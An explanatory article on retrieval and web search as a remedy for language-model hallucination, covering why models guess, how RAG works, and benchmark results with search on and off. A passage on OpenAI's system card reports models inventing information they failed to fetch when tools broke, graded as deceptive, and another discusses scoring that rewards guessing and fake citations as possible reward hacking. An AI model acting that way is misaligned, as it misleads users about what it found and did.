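# Retrieval and web access as a remedy for language model hallucination

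## Why language models make things up, and how looking things up is meant to help

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to answer questions. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are right, and some contain invented dates or book titles. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. The most widely used remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model what it finds, so that the model can base its answer on existing text.

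The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. Early researchers used it for text that strays from a given source, such as a summary that adds a detail the article lacks. With chatbots, it came to include statements that contradict real-world facts. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* calls the first kind faithfulness hallucinations and the second factuality hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. To cover both uses, a hallucination can be defined as a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by anything the model learned or received. Under this definition, answering "I don't know" is not a hallucination. Published hallucination rates often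 rest on narrower definitions, so two rates may not measure the same thing.

### Why prediction and grading produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

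Hallucination starts in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that has seen enough examples gets spelling and grammar right even in new sentences, because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares predicting birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's date of birth, which no algorithm could learn to do. The model still supplies a date because it has learned from biographies that one follows "was born on".

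Kalai and colleagues make this exact by turning writing into a sorting test. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible falsehoods. Let the model sort the pile by calling a statement valid whenever it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If err_sort is the share it sorts wrongly, and err is the share of its own output that is false, then

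err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model places on statements above the threshold and the probability that real text places there. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. That leaves roughly twice the sorting error. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones for two reasons. First, any falsehood that passes the test has a high enough probability to turn up in the model's output. Second, when a truth fails the test, it falls among the low-scoring statements, nearly all of which are false, and a calibrated model must give that group about as much total probability as real text does.

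A related bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, based on the idea that the more items a sample contains only once, the more it has probably missed altogether. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Both versions assume training text without errors, so models trained on real text, which has many, should do worse. Both also apply only to calibrated models fresh from pretraining. An uncalibrated system can avoid hallucinating, as a lookup table does if it stores the chemical symbol for gold and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

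Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and let it continue. To see whether it could use the fact, they asked about it in several wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Frontier models still failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without intermediate reasoning, and they did worst on the rare facts. Developers probably favour Wikipedia in training, so we can infer little from this result about obscure material such as a village council's minutes. But in a good share of the errors,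 the model had stored the fact and failed to recall it when asked, so a page with the answer on it could help even a model that in some sense already has the answer.

Later training could teach models to hold back when unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests for the fact that it often does not. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for an abstention, that is, for declining to answer. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and "I don't know" has none, so under this rule abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's confidence. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave abstention no credit and the tenth gave a little. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

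| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, with nearly three times as many false answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then tested a simple safeguard in which four leading models generated two answers and abstained if they disagreed. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looks only at accuracy would discard the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and deducted a point for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score. It is still unclear how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from such incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward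 Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment.

Retrieval supplies knowledge but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing, a model shaped by accuracy scores still gains by guessing. This can happen because some facts, such as a private person's birthday, aren't on any page.

### One search, one answer

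A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Answering from that memory alone is called closed-book. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) added a second memory that people can read, correct and replace. The paper's name for the method, retrieval-augmented generation, is still used, usually shortened to RAG.

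Before taking any questions, Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a small neural network to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects close together. The stored embeddings form the index. When a question arrives, a matching network turns it into an embedding too, and the system retrieves the passages whose embeddings fit it best. Other systems match words instead of embeddings, and web products call an existing search engine.

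The system then ranks the results, because a model can read only a limited amount of text. Many systems rank twice. A fast first pass collects candidates, and a reranker then reorders them, in the simplest design by scoring each one separately against the query (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026, *Project Greenhouse*). The software puts the highest-ranked passages into the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer. If the product offers citations, the model or a later program attaches a link to a sentence or paragraph. The system produces this link too, and it can be wrong even when the sentence is right.

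Lewis and colleagues wrote the core of this as a formula:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and z is a retrieved passage. The left side is the probability that the system gives answer y to question x. The weight the retriever gives to passage z for this question is p(z|x), and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes y when given both the question and that passage. The sign Σ_z means a sum over the passages, and the equality is approximate because the sum includes only the top few, five or ten in training, out of millions.

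In an invented example, someone asks when the lighthouse on the island of Tarsk was first lit, and the retriever returns a museum page with weight 0.8 and a travel blog with weight 0.2. The model writes "1871" with probability 0.9 given the museum page and 0.1 given the blog. The total probability of "1871" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In each product, the first factor measures how well the passage fits the question, and the second measures how likely the model is to give that answer from the passage. Neither measures whether the passage is true. If "1871" were a misprint on the museum page, the model would still write it with probability 0.74.

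Most current systems put several passages into one input instead of summing over them, but a retriever still selects the passages and a language model still reads them. As in the 2020 system, the model can also draw on its parametric memory. On a set of real Google queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. In a separate test, where the model had to write quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on a retrieved document for the first word of a book title and then seemed to complete the title from memory. This is useful when the memory is correct, but it also means that an answer shown with a page did not necessarily come from that page.

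### From one search to many

Early RAG systems typically searched once, using the question itself as the query. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser instead. At each step the model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, or quote an extract. The software saved each quotation with the page's title and domain, and when browsing ended the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations. The team trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task and about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

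DeepMind's GopherCite, described by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, followed three months later. It returned to a single search, sending the question to Google, and focused on supporting the answer with evidence. Each answer came with a quotation, and the software could restrict the model's output so that the quotation matched the page word for word. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported on 80% of a set of factual questions. GopherCite could also decline to answer, and when it skipped the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figure rose to 90% of those it answered.

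These ideas reached the public in 2023, when Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search function came in 2024. Products that search the web and return a written answer with links are now called generative search engines. Slower "deep research" products came later, and these work through many sources and return a report. *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research as leading examples.

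The biggest change since GopherCite is that the model in a typical chatbot now directs the search. It decides whether to search at all, answers questions it treats as easy without looking anything up, and writes its own queries when it does search. Lin and colleagues describe agentic search as models using search tools in loops. The model splits a question into parts, issues a query, examines the results, identifies what is missing and tries again with different words. A surrounding program, the harness, runs each search, returns the results and helps determine when to stop.

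In the test set-up of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a search tool returns up to ten results with short extracts, and a second tool opens a page. *OpenResearcher* (2026) adds a tool that finds a given phrase within a page, on the grounds that search extracts are incomplete and long pages are hard to scan. Searching in a loop lets the model recover from a bad first query, but it also creates new places for error. In LiveBrowseComp, the page-opening tool returns a summary written towards the model's stated goal, so the model may never see the page's own words. After 250 steps, the model must also give a final answer whether or not it has found one, which puts it under pressure to guess, like a student in an exam.

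### True, supported, correctly cited

When a model answers using search, each statement can be right or wrong in three ways that people easily confuse. A statement is factually accurate if it is true, whatever its source. It is grounded if the pages the model retrieved or cited support it, even if it is false. It is correctly cited if the link beside it leads to the page that supports it.

The user in the Tarsk example might also ask about the building. The lighthouse was in fact first lit in 1871, is 24 metres tall and has granite walls. Its last keeper left in 1988. The museum page says it was first lit in 1871. The travel blog swaps the digits of the height and gives 42 metres. Neither page mentions the walls or the keeper. The model answers, "The lighthouse was first lit in 1871 and is 42 metres tall. It is built of granite, and its last keeper left in 1979."

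| | A retrieved page supports it | No retrieved page supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | First lit in 1871: taken from the museum page | Built of granite: recalled from parametric memory |
| **False** | 42 metres tall: copied faithfully from the blog | Last keeper left in 1979: made up |

A grader who checks whether each claim is true passes 1871 and the granite, while a grader who checks whether the retrieved pages support it passes 1871 and the 42 metres. Both report a score of 50%, but they disagree about half the answer. A study that defines hallucination as unfaithfulness to the sources would count the granite as a hallucination, while one that defines it as falsehood would count the granite as correct. A citation can also be wrong when the claim is true and a retrieved page supports it. If the link after "1871" leads to the blog, which gives no date, a reader who follows it will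 not be able to confirm the year there.

Retrieval gives the model text to copy, which moves statements from the right-hand column of this table to the left. Whether they also move from the bottom row to the top depends on how reliable the retrieved pages are. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT quoted an unreliable website and answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

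Researchers often measure support anyway because it is easier to judge than truth. Nakano and colleagues found it much easier to judge whether a set of sources backs a claim than whether the claim is true, which can take expertise and independent research. A clear procedure also helps raters agree. But the two measures can give very different results. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and had people grade the same answers in two ways. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, while raters who had the dataset's reference answers judged 22.4% truthful. The underlying model, without search, scored 31.0% for truthfulness, though it gave informative answers less often. The gap between support and truth would be smaller on ordinary questions.

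One trap question was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan from a page about the drink. Menick and colleagues saw that hardly anyone publishes a page saying that an energy drink does not make people grow wings, so there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. A system rewarded for supported answers will learn to favor the false answer to such questions, because it can find a quotation for it.

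## How much errors fall when search is switched on

Researchers can measure what search contributes by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off, then grading both sets of answers the same way. Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research made an early comparison of this kind in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). Human judges found that chatbots with retrieval invented substantially less knowledge than chatbots without it. Those chatbots were small by today's standards. Current models get far more right from memory, so search has fewer errors to correct, and how many it corrects depends heavily on what people ask.

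### Biographies and broad topics

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, includes a test in which models wrote long answers to the same prompts with browsing on and off. The prompts came from two public test sets, FActScore and LongFact. FActScore prompts call for biographies of notable people, while LongFact prompts call for detailed answers about specific objects, such as a person or a place, or about broad concepts. The answers were graded by o3, the reasoning model that gpt-5-thinking replaced. It listed the factual claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate in this test is the share of claims that are wrong, so it measures factual accuracy rather than groundedness.

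Each cell below shows the error rate OpenAI measured without browsing, then the rate with browsing, and the relative change in brackets.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% (−36%) | 1.4% → 0.8% (−43%) | 3.7% → 1.0% (−73%) |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% (−33%) | 1.8% → 0.8% (−56%) | 3.7% → 1.0% (−73%) |
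| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% (0%) | 3.1% → 1.9% (−39%) | 7.8% → 2.1% (−73%) |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% (−24%) | 7.9% → 5.1% (−35%) | 24.2% → 5.7% (−76%) |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% (+35%) | 9.6% → 4.1% (−57%) | 37.7% → 5.1% (−86%) |

On biographies, search removed about three quarters of the errors, and more than that for o4-mini. The proportional drop was similar for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, but o3 started with far more errors. Its wrong claims fell from about 1 in 4 to 1 in 18, while gpt-5-thinking's fell from 1 in 27 to 1 in 100. Search helped much less on broad concepts, where o4-mini's error rate rose. A biography is full of arbitrary details such as dates, places and job titles, which a model gets wrong for the same reason it gets birthdays wrong. An explanation of a broad concept mostly repeats what thousands of texts agree on, so the model seldom needs to look anything up.

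Switching from o3 to gpt-5-thinking reduced errors more than giving o3 a browser. In OpenAI's tests on biographies, o3 made errors in 5.7% of its claims with browsing on, and gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate without browsing. The same was true on both halves of LongFact. Even GPT-4o, an older model, made errors in only 5.6% of its claims on biographies without browsing, compared with 24.2% for o3. Missing knowledge is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap, since o3 is newer and comes from the same company. More likely, o3 was more willing to state details it was unsure of, and search partly made up for this.

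The error rates near 1% are less reliable than the large falls. OpenAI had people check a similar judge, used on real ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did. Still, with a judge this uncertain, the true rate behind a measured 1% could easily be half or double that. The judge also searches the same web as the model, so if both find the same mistaken page, the judge will pass the mistake and browsing will look a little better than it is.

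Everyday questions are harder than biographies of notable people. OpenAI tested models with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. The figures for o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. The 1.0% from FActScore is therefore not a reliable estimate for ordinary use, even for the same model with the same tool.

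These rates also apply only when the browsing tool works. In another test in the system card, OpenAI gave models tasks that required tools such as a browser, but disabled the tools or made them return error codes. It graded 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive, for instance because the model invented information it had failed to fetch.

Figures published with newer models often compare one model with the next, so they show little about how much of the improvement comes from search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with a search tool enabled, GPT-5.2 gave 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra.

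### Why short questions no longer tell systems apart

Search helps most with short factual questions. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for the same model with web search. Wrong answers therefore make up at most 4.9%, a fall of nearly nine tenths. GPT-4o got 44% right from memory, and a version of it built for search got 90%. These figures come from separate runs, so the comparisons are rough, but small differences in set-up cannot explain gains of 40 points or more. Search also narrowed the gap between the two models from 11 points to 5.

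Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, so a system that made no mistakes would score about 97%. A score of 95.1% is only about two points below that, so two search systems of quite different quality could both score about 95%.

The test's format makes this likely, because each question has one short, indisputable answer that must not change over time. The question's writer must also have been able to establish the answer, so there is usually a page that contains it. The model only has to find that page and copy a name or a date from it, which leaves little opportunity to add something the page lacks. LongFact has a related weakness, because its topics are so well covered on the web that GPT-5 models make errors in only about 1% of claims without search.

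### What Google's FACTS scores can and cannot show

Harder questions might leave more room for search to reduce errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of four tests from Google, two of which bear on this. FACTS Parametric asks closed-book questions, while FACTS Search gives every model the same search tool, the Brave Search API. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on Parametric and 73.2% on Search, but because these are separate tests, the 43-point difference may not be due to search alone.

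The same subtraction gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a gain of less than one point, from 63.2% to 63.9%, but that doesn't show that search is useless to that model either, because the two tests contain different questions, which Google filtered in different ways. For Parametric, Google started from questions that many users had shown interest in, had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them with search, and kept those whose answers had support in Wikipedia. It then gave the questions to five open-weight models without search and discarded every question that any of the five got right. Human annotators checked the remaining 2,104. Examples include the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical, and the win-loss record of the boxer Cristian Mijares.

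Most of the 1,884 questions in FACTS Search require several steps. For example, one is about the combined birth years of three boxers identified only by their Olympic appearances. FACTS Search excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, which makes search look more necessary than it would on an unfiltered set. One part of the test also excludes questions that Gemini could answer with search, which makes search look less effective. These filters affect some models more than others, so the difference between a model's scores with and without search has no clear meaning.

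The paper reports one direct comparison of results with and without search. It involves "two-hop" questions, which make up nearly half of the Search questions and replace a name with a description. For example, a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Before the final filtering, Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of such questions correctly without search and 38% with it. That gain is small compared with SimpleQA's. A model that can't work out who the question is about will search for the wrong thing. Newer models seem to manage this much better, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on FACTS Search as a whole, averaging between three and four searches per question.

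The suite's other tests don't use the web. FACTS Multimodal consists of questions about images. In FACTS Grounding, the model receives a document and a request, and must answer from that document alone. A response passes only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74.2% of the time, GPT-5 69.6% and o3 36.2%. This in effect tests how well models answer after a perfect search, and many answers still failed. The scores are rough, because the judges Cheng and colleagues tested agreed with a set of labelled examples only 68–81% of the time, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a failure rate as high as o3's.

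### HalluHard: long answers on difficult subjects

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because existing tests had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from obscure ones with between 5 and 30. All of these papers date from 2023 or earlier, so they were probably in the models' training data. The medical questions draw on published guidelines such as those from NICE, the British body that advises on treatment. The programming questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

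Each conversation has three turns. After the tested model answers the opening question, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up, and later another. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. In the three fields other than programming, the judge then works claim by claim:

1. It extracts atomic claims, meaning single checkable facts, each with the reference the model gave for it.
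2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, deciding after each one whether it has enough.
3. It opens the most promising sources in full, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it cannot tell, it hands the claim to a model that can search further.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the work it cites does not exist or is cited with the wrong details, which Fan and colleagues call reference failure, or if the work does not support the claim, which they call content-grounding failure. They illustrate the second with the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper cited for this exists but does not support it, because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that stay the same. Since both kinds of failure concern the citation, some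 of the claims counted as hallucinations may be true.

HalluHard's judge reads the full source, whereas an earlier judge, SAFE, used only the short extracts in search results. This matters because the sentence that settles a claim is often deeper in the page. To compare the judges, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. HalluHard's judge agreed with their shared verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. HalluHard's judge is therefore decent at judging content, though less consistent than a second human.

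Programming needs a different check, because a function that looks invented may have been defined earlier in the same answer. The judge therefore reads the whole response and flags it if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function. Programming is scored per response and everything else per claim, so the overall average mixes two kinds of rate.

Only two models were tested both with and without search, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open-weight models had no built-in search. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without search, followed by the rate with it.

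| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest rate of all the models tested without search, but Opus 4.5's was lower when both could search. A model's hallucination rate without search is evidently a poor guide to how well it will use a search tool.

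The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, but both rises are small enough to be due to chance. With about 1,500 legal claims in each condition, two identical systems would differ by at least 2.1 points about one time in five. A difference of at least 3.3 points would be about as common between two sets of 600 programming responses. Claims from the same conversation also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes chance differences even larger. Changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering the legal questions had a bigger effect than search did. Without search, its rate was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Search therefore brought no measurable benefit in those two cases, compared with a fall of more than 50 points elsewhere.

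The legal questions suggest part of the reason. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the model must decide whether a witness may testify that the mechanic had spoken, the night before, of leaving for a distant city. The answer depends on applying a rule of evidence that any textbook covers, so looking up the rule again adds little. This doesn't explain the programming results, where search halved the error rate for GPT-5.2-thinking but didn't lower it for Opus 4.5 on the same questions. Evidently, how a model uses its search tool matters as well as the subject.

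### Real references, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content-grounding failures separately. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content-grounding failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content-grounding failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

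These two rates overlap, because a work that doesn't exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that have a correct reference to a work that does not support them:

| Research questions | Wrong or invented reference | Correct reference, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
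| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, the middle column barely changes. The model's overall improvement is about as large as its drop in bad references, and nearly half of its claims still cite a real paper that doesn't support them. This error is in one way harder to catch than an invented title, which a quick search would expose, because the reader has to open the paper to find the problem.

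Search fixes references easily because the results already contain titles and links, which the model can copy. To support a detailed claim, the model has to open the paper and find the passage. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models in this test could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied much more on encyclopedic sources. Fan and colleagues think this difference in sources probably explains why Opus 4.5 did better. If so, part of its lead comes from citing pages that it could read and the judge could easily check, though a specialist might still prefer a citation to the original paper.

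In the three fields with citations, both models' hallucination rates rose from turn to turn, because a model's earlier answers become part of its input and it builds on them. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell as the conversations moved from building something broad to fixing one function.

### When search did not stop invented references

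Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GHOSTCITE* that online search had no consistent effect across models, which seems to conflict with the fall in reference failures on HalluHard. They asked 13 models, with and without search, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, then checked whether the titles existed. Half of the roughly 332,000 references they could read had titles that did not exist. That share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

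The effect of search is hard to isolate because Xu and colleagues switched it on together with chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step. A benefit from one could have hidden a harm from the other. The task also gives a model little reason to search. HalluHard requires sources for the answer to a question, whereas this task required a list of fixed length in a strict format, which a model can produce from memory in one go.

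The dates of the references suggest that the models rarely searched effectively. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Search should help most with recent papers, because those are the ones models are least able to recall from memory. Half of the lists were made with search on, and if those had contained many papers that the models had found, the figure for 2025 could not be so close to 100%. Xu and colleagues conclude that invented references reflect a fundamental limit in what models know about the literature. That may be right for models working from memory, but we can infer little from it about a model that looks up each title.

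A second experiment raises a doubt about looking up titles. Xu and colleagues gave the same models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were valid, with both search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average. This is worse than chance, which is odd and may point to a fault in the set-up. But the invalid references came from published papers, and other papers had copied some of them. One incorrect reference appears in 16 of the papers that Xu and colleagues examined and has 220 citations on Google Scholar. A model that searches for such a title will find it in the reference lists of the papers that copied it.

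### What a large gain depends on

In both OpenAI's test and HalluHard, search tended to help most where the model did worst without it. Among o3's three sets of prompts, the relative fall was largest on biographies, where it made the most errors without search. Opus 4.5 followed this pattern across all four HalluHard fields. Its hallucination rate fell by about two thirds in medicine and research, where it had been around 85%, and by a quarter in law, where it had been 45%. It did not fall in programming, where it had been lowest. GPT-5.2-thinking's gain in programming is an exception to the pattern.

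Search reduces errors most when the model doesn't already know the answer but can find and read it. The FACTS Parametric questions meet both conditions by design, since none of the five open-weight models knew the answers and Wikipedia contains them all. A model with a search tool should therefore do very well on a question such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Models also know little about the obscure research papers in HalluHard, but search helps less there because the papers' titles are easy to find on the web while the details are in the PDFs.

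Answer length also matters, because a date copied from a page is a single claim, while a three-turn discussion of a medical guideline contains dozens that each need support. Even with search, Opus 4.5 failed on about 30% of claims in medicine and research, although gpt-5-thinking had already reached 95% accuracy on the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

Fan and colleagues also asked the models a separate set of 350 short questions, some about made-up artworks and papers and others about real but little-known ones, such as works by minor artists in local galleries. The models tended to guess about the real works and abstain on the made-up ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains some trace of a little-known work, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but none of a made-up one. Search therefore has the most guesses to replace when the subject is real but obscure.

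Search reduces errors most when a model can't answer from memory and the web covers the subject well. These conditions often don't occur together, because models are trained largely on web text and tend to do poorly on subjects the web barely covers. The clearest exception is events after training ended, which may be covered on hundreds of pages that the model was never trained on. Accuracy on news questions then depends almost entirely on finding the right report. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that this was the weakest step in a test of six models with web search.

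## Finding the right page, and what models do when they do not

A model can fail to find the right page at several points. It may not search at all, for example because it confuses a new event with something in its training data and answers from memory.

A model that does search may write a poor query. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents (models that search in a loop) commonly paste a web address into a search engine that expects words. A query can also rest on a misreading of the question. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question whose clues identified the state of Idaho and whose answer was the mountain bluebird. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the place could be abroad and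 settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then interpreted the other clues to fit Uttarakhand and answered with a Himalayan bird.

A model may not be able to reach the right page. Search engines don't index everything, and some publishers, including the BBC, use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' software not to access their pages. Software that does reach a page may be unable to read its format.

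The right page can also rank too low for the model to see it, or rank well without the model opening it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque. The search results included three of the four pages that held the evidence. The model instead twice opened parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

The hardest failure to notice is when a model uses a page on the right subject that gives different details. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 cited a page and answered 10%, but the BBC Hindi article the question was based on gave 7%.

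### Six chatbots and the day's news

The question about sailors comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a large test of chatbots on fresh news. The test drew on the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services on each of 14 days in February 2026. The services publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of one another. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, for a total of 2,100. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, a place or an exact quotation, and had five answer options. Six chatbots answered every question with their own search tools switched on.

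| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so its first-place lead of less than a point over Grok 4 means little. Still, four of the six chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of the questions, which were usually about events less than a day old.

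When Suzgun and colleagues disabled search and repeated the US and Canada questions, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, by 46 points, and GPT-5's the least, by 31. The drop understates how many questions needed a search, because some of the right answers without it were lucky guesses. The events happened after training ended, but random guessing among five options yields 20%, and a model that knows the background to a story can often rule some options out.

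The options also help a chatbot that has searched, because it can discard those that conflict with what it found. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions both with and without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, so the error rate more than doubled. Accuracy fell by about 22 points for GPT-4o mini and about 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five options, so 70% is closer to the accuracy they would get. Even 70% may be too high, since the questions stated the date and were precisely worded, and BBC stories are easier to find than those of smaller outlets. Suzgun and colleagues did not manage to have people answer the same questions while the news was fresh, so we don't know how well a person with a search engine would have done.

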